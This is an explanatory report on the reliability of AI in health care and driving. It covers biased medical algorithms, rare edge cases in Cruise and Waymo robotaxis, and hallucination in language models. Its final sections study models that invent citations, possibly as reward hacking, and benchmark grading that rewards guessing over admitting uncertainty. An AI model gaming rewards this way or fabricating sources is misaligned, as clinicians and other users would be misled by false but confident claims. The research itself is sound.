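A developer could easily have missed this. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity, because cost is a good measure of how much care people use. The error was using cost to measure need in groups with unequal access to care. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reported that the bias fell by 84% when the researchers retrained the program to take account of patients' health instead of relying on cost.

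### Newer models

These studies date from 2019 to 2021, but *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found similar gaps in a newer type of system, a foundation model with broad initial training on images and text together. On the Boston X-rays, the share of ill patients the model classified as healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. As in the older classifiers, groups with more missed disease had fewer false diagnoses.

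A language model that advises on triage could acquire bias by the same routes, since it learns from what people have written about patients and their care. It is easier to test than an X-ray model in one respect, because an auditor can submit the same case description many times, change only the patient's stated race, sex or insurance, and compare the urgency the model assigns. If the advice changes with a detail that has no medical relevance, the model is using that detail. This test misses bias that enters through other clues, such as a patient's address, or through a faulty reading that stays the same in every version.

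### Remedies, and whether they survive a change of hospital

More data from the neglected group is the obvious remedy, and often the best one if the group is rare and its measurements and labels are sound. When developers can't get more data, they can change what the training rewards. Ordinary training minimises the average error. Reweighting counts each error in a small group more heavily, as if the group were larger. A third method minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst. These can lead to different choices among the same models:

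| | Accuracy, larger group (90%) | Accuracy, smaller group (10%) | Overall | Groups weighted equally | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | 77% | **95.0%** | 87.0% | 77% |
| Model B | 95% | 89% | 94.4% | **92.0%** | 89% |
| Model C | 91% | 90% | 90.9% | 90.5% | **90%** |

Ordinary training selects A, equal weighting selects B, and the worst-group rule selects C. Moving from A to B prevents 12 errors per 100 patients in the smaller group and adds two per 100 in the larger one. Moving from B to C prevents one more error per 100 in the smaller group but adds four per 100 in the larger one, so few hospitals would choose it. If the labels for the smaller group are wrong, both equal weighting and the worst-group rule make the model fit those wrong labels more closely.

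Another approach leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold for raising an alarm. If the model's scores run low for young patients, a lower threshold for them will catch more of those who are ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues objected that thresholds for small groups are uncertain, that people don't always describe their race in the same way, and that equalising both kinds of error can require deliberately making results worse for some groups. The number of thresholds also grows quickly as categories are combined. The Boston collection has two sexes, five age bands, six categories of race and three of insurance, so covering every combination would require 180 thresholds.

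*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether remedies applied during training still work when the model is used elsewhere. The researchers trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods with different settings. Some methods reweighted the groups or focused on the group for which the model performed worst. Others tried to remove information about the patient's group from the features the model extracts from an image.

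The researchers measured the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model missed disease. With ordinary training, the gap in detecting an enlarged heart was 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several of the methods closed this gap on Boston images with little loss of AUC.

Models with a high AUC on X-rays from Boston also had a high AUC on X-rays from other places, but a model's fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. The researchers compared each model's fairness gap in Boston with its gap elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and grouping. In five combinations the correlation was negative, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more it was positive but weak. In some it was very strong, such as 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs with patients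 grouped by age.

A likely reason is that a method tuned to one hospital corrects for that hospital's mix of patients and diseases, and the mix varies widely between hospitals. "No finding" applied to 40% of the Boston images but only 10% of those from Stanford, in California. Demographic shortcuts, which are similar to the shortcuts based on hospital markings, also seem to contribute. Yang and colleagues found larger fairness gaps in models whose internal features contained more information about a patient's age, sex or race. The models with the least such information were often the fairest on data from other hospitals. This finding is useful for choosing a model, but it is only a correlation across models. The evidence is weaker for race than for age and sex because only one of the outside collections recorded race.

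A hospital therefore can't rely on a developer's evidence that a model is fair, even if the evidence is sound for the developer's patients. It has to measure the gaps between subgroups again in its own patients.

### Why the criteria conflict

A hospital that does this must decide what to compare. It could require the model to detect the same share of ill patients in each group, to raise false alarms for the same share of healthy patients in each group, or to raise alarms that are equally likely to be correct in each group. When the illness is more common in some groups than in others, an imperfect model can't meet all three requirements at once.

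The earlier example of one detector at two places with different prevalence shows why. It made errors at the same rates in both, but 69% of its alarms were true at one place and only 16% at the other. Two groups of patients in the same hospital can differ in the same way. The general relationship is

false alarm rate = sensitivity × p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V

where *p* is the prevalence in the group and *V* is the share of alarms that are true. If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same *V* but different prevalence, their false alarm rates must differ. The only exceptions for a model that detects any disease at all are equal prevalence and a false alarm rate of zero. Data Responsibly's *Fairness reader* (2024) includes two of the papers that established results of this kind, one by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and one by Chouldechova (2017).

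The conflict appears in real data too. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' X-ray models missed disease more often in women and younger patients, but a "no finding" result was more often correct for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. Yang and colleagues found that models with smaller gaps in error rates for "no finding" tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right.

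The choice therefore has to depend on how the system is used. When missing a disease does the most harm, as in screening, there is a strong case for requiring equal sensitivity across groups. When a score allocates scarce places, it makes more sense to require that patients with the same score be equally ill, which is the test that Obermeyer and colleagues applied. The result of that test depends heavily on the outcome being compared, since the program they studied passed when the outcome was cost but failed when it was health.

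### What one reviewer can see

A biased output usually looks reasonable on its own. An oxygen reading of 94% is plausible for any patient, and most patients with a "no finding" label are healthy. In the care programme, a physician who received a Black patient's file would have seen a score and some background, but not the healthier white patients with higher scores. Physicians could recommend patients who had not qualified automatically. Even so, Black patients made up 18.2% of the programme's members, close to their 17.7% share of those who qualified automatically. These figures don't isolate the effect of the physicians' decisions, but they give no sign that physician review corrected much of the bias.

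A person reviewing scans may also be unable to see the information that the bias depends on. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes experiments in which models identified patients' self-reported race from scans, even those too degraded for experts to recognise as medical images. People can't identify race from the same images, so a radiologist can't tell by looking at a scan whether race influenced the result.

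Finding the fault requires comparing error rates across more patients than one clinician will see. Suppose a model misses 20% of ill patients in one group and 30% in another. An auditor would need about 290 ill patients from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of all patients and a tenth of its members are ill, that means checking the records of about 29,000 patients. A small hospital would have to pool its data with other hospitals, but pooling can hide a gap specific to that hospital, just as it can hide drift.

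An audit also needs a source of truth that doesn't share the bias. Radiologists wrote the reports that supplied the X-ray labels, and a radiologist who learned from similar cases may under-diagnose the same groups as the model. A radiologist who makes the same mistake as the model will see no reason to override it, and an audit that treats such reports as the truth will count the mistake as a correct answer. Sjoding and colleagues could measure the oximeter's error because blood samples gave them a second measurement of the same patients, and Obermeyer and colleagues could compare cost with diagnoses and laboratory results. For chest X-rays, an auditor could use later CT scans, biopsies or hospital admissions, although patients wrongly sent home would be less likely to have those records.

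## Rare situations the system was not prepared for

To compare error rates between groups, an auditor needs enough cases in each group. Some situations, called edge cases, have come up only once or never in a system's record, so the auditor has too little data to measure an error rate. Much of the best evidence about edge cases comes from driverless cars, which cover millions of miles on public roads in view of regulators, cameras and other drivers.

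### Why rare events are common

Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of very odd event on the road, such as a piano sliding off a lorry, and each kind happens once in a billion miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year will almost certainly never see a piano slide off a lorry. But an event of some kind on the list happens about once every 10,000 miles, so the same driver encounters about one a year, and a fleet that covers two million miles a week encounters about 200 a week. After 100 million miles, the fleet will have encountered fewer than a tenth of the kinds, and about 180 of the next week's 200 events will be of a kind missing from its data.

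Nobody knows how many kinds there really are. Alan Turing and his fellow codebreaker I. J. Good found a way to estimate how often new ones will turn up without knowing that number. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ n₁ / N

where *N* is the number of observations and *n₁* is the number of kinds seen exactly once. As an example, imagine a driving log with 2,000 unusual events, one for every 1,000 miles, that an analyst has sorted by kind:

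| How often the kind appears in the log | Kinds | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times or more | 30 | 1,650 |
| 3 to 9 times | 48 | 240 |
| Twice | 25 | 50 |
| Once | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 163 | 2,000 |

Of the 2,000 unusual events in the log, 60 are the only one of their kind, so the estimated chance that the next event will be of a new kind is 60 / 2,000, or 3%. If one event is removed from the log at random, there is a 3% chance that the remaining 1,999 include no other of its kind. The next event should be about as likely to be new to the full log. If a car meets one unusual event per 1,000 miles, it will meet an unseen kind about once in 33,000 miles.

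The estimate assumes that future events come from the same distribution as the log, so it fails if the fleet moves to a city with snow. It also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the events. If "school bus" is a single category, the log may look complete even though it contains no school bus with its lights flashing at night. The estimate also covers only how often new situations occur, not how dangerous they are.

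### High confidence far from the training data

A neural network may give its most confident answers when it meets something unlike its training data, whereas a person usually notices that the thing is strange. To see why, suppose a very small model tells pedestrians from traffic cones by height alone, using a score *s* = 10 × (height in metres − 1.15) and a probability of "pedestrian" equal to 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). In the training data, the cones are below 0.9 metres and the pedestrians are between 1.4 and 1.9. For someone 1.7 metres tall, the model gives a probability of 99.6%. For a four-metre inflatable figure outside a car showroom, it gives a probability that differs from 100% by less than one part in a trillion. The model had no training examples of that height, but the score keeps rising with distance from the dividing line at 1.15 metres.

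Networks that read camera images use millions of numbers instead of one, but many consist of pieces that behave like straight lines, so their scores can also keep growing as inputs get further from the training data. Many must also divide 100% confidence among a fixed list of classes, with no option for "none of these". Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because it adjusts the model using only the training examples. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but such checks miss some.

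A check of this kind is most likely to work on a new object. A rare combination of familiar conditions is harder to detect because each part of the scene looks normal. Suppose there are 20 conditions, such as heavy rain, low sun or roadworks, and each is present on 5% of trips, independently of the others. Any particular four occur together on one trip in 160,000, but about one trip in 63 has at least four of the 20. Developers can't collect examples of each combination. The National Academies add that a car also has to predict how other people will move in such conditions, which takes knowledge of social conventions as well as physics.

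### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was on foot and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, based his 2024 analysis of the crash on the firms' reports.

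Exponent found that the taxi had detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car correctly, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). It put the blame for the collision itself on the hit-and-run driver. The failure that made the case notorious came after the impact:

1. The taxi hit the woman and came to a stop.
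2. The software misidentified the part of the car that had hit her and classified the collision as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists two further errors: the software failed to detect where she was, and it had the car's own position wrong.
3. Because of the side-impact label, the taxi began to pull over instead of staying where it was.
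4. It dragged her about 20 feet. She was injured but survived.

Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, since a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash, but it is dangerous when someone may be under the car. The software used a response suited to a side impact in a different kind of situation. Developers of such systems are familiar with pedestrians, cars and collisions, but it is rare for one vehicle to throw a person under another. Exponent concluded that a human driver would have done better. A driver who has just watched a person disappear below the bonnet has good reason not to move until someone has checked under the car.

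California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that one stated reason was its failure to tell the department, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward again and dragged the woman. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by that morning. Other developers and regulators can learn from an edge case only if the company that encountered it discloses what happened.

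### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side, is out. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, programmed its cars to stop too. It also gave them a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains how these two features came into conflict. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The feature for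 priority vehicles existed before the release but had not caused this behaviour.

Most of Waymo's fleet had the new software by mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past the stop arm. This was the first incident that Waymo later traced to the fault. Another car, in Atlanta, drove around a bus close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and judged that similar incidents had probably already happened, because Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week (NHTSA, 2025).

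Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. The company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Texas officials had asked Waymo to suspend service around schools, but it declined because it considered the fix sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

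Stopped school buses are a common sight. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Even at 2,000 a week, 12 citations in about seven weeks would be fewer than one per 1,000 encounters. The real failure rate was higher, since many violations go unrecorded. But if a fault appears once in 1,000 encounters, a developer has to run about 3,000 realistic ones to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Every car with the same software has the same fault, but one update can reach all of them within days, far faster than human drivers' bad habits can be corrected.

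The update did not end the violations. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one of them from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order changes. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had correctly stopped the car and sent the right question, and the person made the mistake. Human drivers are also a modest standard of comparison, because five of them passed the same bus.

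By late January, Austin's school district had documented 23 violations, some of them after the recall, and Atlanta's had recorded nine since May 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents, so it isn't clear how many came from the original fault, a different fault, or remote assistants' mistakes.

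### How many miles would show that a car is safe

If rare failures appear only on the road, a developer might hope to prove a car safe by driving it far enough. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, worked out the distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Their benchmark was the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths happen at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet is at least as safe as the average, its developer has to drive so far without a death that a fleet with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of the same luck:

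e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / r ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance without a death. If one death occurs, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, the developer will need more than ten billion miles of driving to have a good chance of showing it.

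Waymo had driven about 271 million miles without a person at the wheel by the end of June 2026, just short of the 275 million in the calculation. That total doesn't settle the matter, because the 275 million applies only if nobody has died, and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The benchmark also covers every kind of US road, including rural highways, while Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas.

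Software changes are a more basic difficulty, because the calculation assumes a constant rate *r* and each release can alter it, as the August 2025 release did for school buses. In the first half of 2026, the fleet drove roughly 3.5 million miles a week. At that pace, one version would have to stay in use for about a year and a half to collect 275 million miles of its own, but Waymo began to replace the August release after eleven weeks. Miles from earlier versions should still count for something, because most of the system stays the same between releases and developers usually change it to make it safer. How much they count depends on engineers' judgement about what the change could have affected. In the school-bus case, engineers missed an interaction between the new prediction method and an existing feature.

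### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Deaths are too rare for a quick comparison of automated and human drivers, so researchers use more frequent outcomes such as injuries and insurance claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the kinds of crash automated driving systems have, summarises earlier results for Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance, also does this. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The newest figures come from Waymo itself.

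| Data | Driverless miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports, 2024 study | 7.1 million | 80% for crashes with any injury, 55% for police-reported crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% for property damage, 92% for bodily injury |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | about 50 million | 68% for crashes serious enough to report to police |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | about 271 million | 82% for crashes with any injury, 95% for serious injury or worse |

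The different kinds of data agree impressively well. The insurance study also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver-assistance features, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Waymo's 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, though the exact percentage is uncertain because there were so few Waymo crashes.

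The results are averages for particular places. In the IIHS analysis, Austin was the only city where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo has driven far less there than in Phoenix, San Francisco or Los Angeles, so the Austin figure is probably the least certain, but it is still a reason not to assume the average applies to a new city. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo drew its human benchmarks from surface streets, so those comparisons provide little evidence about freeways.

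Averages also hide rare faults, for the same reason that they hide errors in small groups of patients. A fleet can have a much lower crash rate than human drivers and still have a fault that would eventually kill a child. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises a study of 56.7 million miles that split crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Cars pass through intersections constantly, so developers have plenty of data on them. The school-bus violations did not appear in any of these crash figures because none of the cars that passed buses had hit anyone.

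### Simulation, scenario lists and targeted data

Developers can create rare situations in a simulator instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. For example, they can replay a recorded near miss thousands of times with a faster cyclist or a wetter road. They can also make dangerous events more common than in reality and correct for this afterwards. If drivers cut in front of the car 1,000 times as often in the simulator as on the road, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. A few thousand simulated miles can then provide as much information about cutting in as millions of real miles.

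In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, against a scenario catalogue, which lists situations that a car must handle and sets a pass mark for each. They ran the tests in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 abilities tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also uncovered several dangerous situations that nobody had known were a problem for it. These results don't indicate how safe a commercial driverless taxi is, because those have had far more development, but they show that outside testers can find unknown faults before a car is used in public.

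Targeted collection can help with a situation the developer already has in mind by supplying real examples of it. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met with the Austin school district in December 2025 to review data on the various light patterns of the district's buses. The January incident came after that meeting, but its immediate cause was the remote assistant's answer, so it is not a fair test of the new data.

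None of these methods can put an upper limit on the remaining risk. Write the crash rate per mile as

crash rate = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + f_u c_u

where each *f* is how often a kind of situation occurs per mile and each *c* is the chance that it ends in a crash. The last term stands for all the kinds that nobody has listed. Testing can measure and reduce every *c* except the last one. In the driving log, the Good-Turing estimate gives *f_u* as about 0.00003 per mile. If one unseen situation in 10,000 leads to a crash, these situations cause one crash per 330 million miles. If one in ten does, they cause one per 330,000 miles, which is about as often as human drivers crash for all reasons, going by Liu and colleagues' comparison. The log can't distinguish between the two, because it has no examples of the situations in question.

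Fixing known problems one at a time can also leave similar ones unfixed. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after trouble with construction zones, and recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company returned to freeways in July. In November, the California DMV banned Waymo from freeways after three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the DMV noted these incidents followed corrective action for similar ones in May. Floods and a power cut have also caused problems for the cars in the past year.

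### When a person can help

People often improvise well in situations they have never met. The drone pilots who won after the track changed improvised at racing speed. When a power failure put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked the road. A driver who has never seen a whole district lose power can still work out that they should slow down and take turns.

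But a person can only help if the case reaches them in time. Even at walking pace, a car covers 20 feet in about five seconds, so a remote assistant would have had only that long to notice the Cruise taxi, understand that someone was underneath and stop it. A person is also not always the better driver in an emergency. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model, but it is reasonable to expect a machine to brake more quickly than a person.

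People can help most when the situation is strange and the car can safely wait, but something still has to trigger the request for help. Between September and November 2025, the faulty software treated a stopped school bus as an ordinary case of blocking another vehicle's way, so the cars drove on. In May 2026, CBS News reports, a couple in a driverless Waymo taxi saw construction signs and police lights ahead and thought they were about to die. They recognised the danger immediately but could not steer or brake from the passenger seats.

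## Fabricated and omitted information in generative models

A language model that summarises a hospital stay writes dozens of statements about symptoms, drugs and test results. Any of them may be false, and the summary may omit the most important fact. A nurse therefore has more to check than with a sepsis model, which gives a single score.

### What counts as a hallucination

If a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, a summary that says the patient has no allergies contradicts its source. A summary that includes a temperature nobody took adds information that isn't in its source, which most researchers count as the same kind of error. If a model answers a question about the allergy by citing a trial that never took place, the answer conflicts with real-world facts, whatever the record contains. If every sentence in the summary is true but the allergy is missing, the error is an omission.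 A reader can check a summary's sentences against the record and a citation against the medical literature, but when information is omitted, there is no sentence to check.

A model can reach a wrong diagnosis by weighing accurate facts badly, as a physician can, without making anything up. Studies often fail to separate such errors from hallucinations. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation of an advice tool for primary care in Africa, counted any "fabricated or clinically inaccurate information" as hallucination and found it in 50 of 1,469 answers (3.4%). In eight, the tool contradicted the clinician's notes, for example by stating that there were no signs of dehydration when the notes did not mention hydration. In 14, it misread a drug name or an abbreviation, such as "FGC", which meant "fair general condition" but which the tool expanded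 to "female genital circumcision". In another eight, it misinterpreted a measurement. One of these answers invented nothing but misjudged a real oxygen level of 95%, flagging it as abnormal although the patient was in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level. The evaluators' comments on the other 20 answers were too vague to classify the errors.

Image-reading models raise the same difficulty. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* reports fabricated findings in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments by older models such as Gemini 2.0. A description of a fracture that isn't in the image contradicts its source, but developers of a conventional classifier would call the same mistake a false alarm and count it against specificity. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, gives no combined rate, because definitions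 and methods vary so much.

### Why true training text still produces false statements

A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it gives high probability to the text in a very large collection. The result, called a base model, writes by sampling from these probabilities. Developers then adjust the model further, in post-training, so that it answers questions helpfully.

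Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that a base model will generally make false statements even if everything in its training text is true. Their method was to compare writing with an easier task. Imagine a test that mixes true statements from the training distribution with an equal number of randomly chosen false ones, all of them plausible, and asks for each whether it is valid. Any language model can take this test if the examiner marks a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that does badly on this test must also write falsehoods:

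err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- *err* is the share of the base model's output that is false.
- *err_iiv* is the share of statements that the model gets wrong on the "Is it valid?" test. Random answers would give one half.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among all the plausible ones. The ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- *δ* measures miscalibration. The pass mark on the test is a probability of 1/|E|, and *δ* is the difference between how often the model's own output is above that mark and how often the training text is.

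In the proof, any false statement that the test accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the model will sometimes write it. Any true statement that the test rejects has a probability of 1/|E| or less. A calibrated model must produce statements at or below this threshold about as often as they appear in the training text, with *δ* allowing for any difference. True statements at or below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of the output in that range must be false. The factor of two is there because each half of the test contributes only half of the score.

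For example, if a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the best a model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the pass mark is 1/364. Every date's probability is below that mark, so *δ* is zero and the test rejects every date, including the right one. The model is therefore wrong on half of the test, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

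We can't list every fact missing from a training set, but the Good-Turing estimate can gauge how much is missing from the number of facts that appear exactly once, as it does for unusual road events. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The full theorem subtracts small corrections, which lower the guaranteed minimum to about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears many times. In medicine, the equivalent of an obscure birthday might be the dose of a rarely used drug.

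The result requires a small *δ*, which ordinary pretraining tends to produce. If a model assigned too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling down all their probabilities would improve its training score, so training tends to lower them.

Besides lacking facts, models make errors because they repeat falsehoods in their training text and because some are badly suited to a task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably in part because language models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning and spells the word letter by letter, counts correctly.

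### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being correct, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing raises the expected score even when *p* is 1%. A developer who wants to top the leaderboards therefore has a reason to release a model that guesses.

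They propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table gives the average score for two answers, one with a 30% chance of being right and one with an 80% chance:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Answer that is 30% likely to be right | Answer that is 80% likely to be right |
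|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for an error at a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3. They concede that the ideal penalty would match the harm an error does, which varies by use, and that setting it for a general benchmark is impractical. A hospital testing a tool for a single purpose is better placed to choose a penalty. It might accept a 75% threshold for suggesting possible diagnoses, which a physician will then investigate, but want a far higher one for drug doses.

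### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The inequality applies to base models and does not prove that a finished product must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, which is consistent with the bound because the program is badly calibrated in the sense above, with a large *δ*. However, it answers very few questions. Hospitals can accept that limitation for some purposes, so the practical problem is deciding how much to let a system answer.

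Xu and colleagues (2024) used the theory of computation to make a more sweeping argument, that every possible model must hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) sets out proofs of this kind. The proof numbers all possible models and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. The proof is valid, but its "correct answers" are chosen only to contradict the models, and there is no reason to think that medical facts follow that pattern. It also counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know".

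Mohsin and colleagues also use a more natural example, the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. A language model that has to answer yes or no will therefore be wrong on infinitely many inputs. Programmers do ask whether a loop will terminate, as Mohsin and colleagues point out, but again a model can decline to answer. These proofs show that no machine can answer every question correctly, but not how often a discharge summary will contain an invented drug. Kalai and colleagues at least connect the error rate to something measurable in the training data.

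### Post-training and fake citations

Post-training might increase fabrication if developers reward answers that look well supported. Naboulsi tested this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), registering predictions before any model answered a question. The 900 questions covered US case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third asked for well-known sources, a third for obscure but real ones, and a third for sources that do not exist. The main analysis used 12 versions of openly available models, from base models to fully post-trained ones.

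Fabrication was far more common after post-training, at 56.7% compared with 4.8%. The more revealing experiment changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the three original base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for citations also raised fabrication by 28.4 points more than asking for a longer answer did, or by 12.6 points more in the analysis that Naboulsi had originally registered, before correcting the method.

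Naboulsi expected that if rewards were driving the behaviour, post-training would raise fabrication most on the questions where it was most tempting, but this important prediction failed. Instruction-following could explain the other results, since a post-trained model asked for references will supply some, while a base model may just continue the text. Only one person checked the labels, and the models were smaller than the leading commercial ones. Naboulsi concludes that the reward explanation is possible but unproven. Whatever the cause, a clinician who adds "include references" to a prompt may get invented references along with real ones.

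### Measured rates in general models

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a deliberately difficult test built from 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had three turns, and the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. Except in programming, a second language model then opened the cited documents to check the claims. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it.

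| Model | All four subjects | Medical guidelines | Research questions: faulty reference | Research questions: unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 74.0% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 38.2% | 48.8% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 85.6% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 30.2% | 29.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed about four-fifths of the faulty references in both models. It removed less of the unsupported content, 65% for Claude and only 30% for GPT-5.2. Unsupported content fell by at least as many percentage points as faulty references did, but it started much higher. Most errors that remain after a search therefore involve a real source that does not support the claim. These are harder to catch than an invented reference because the link works and the title looks right.

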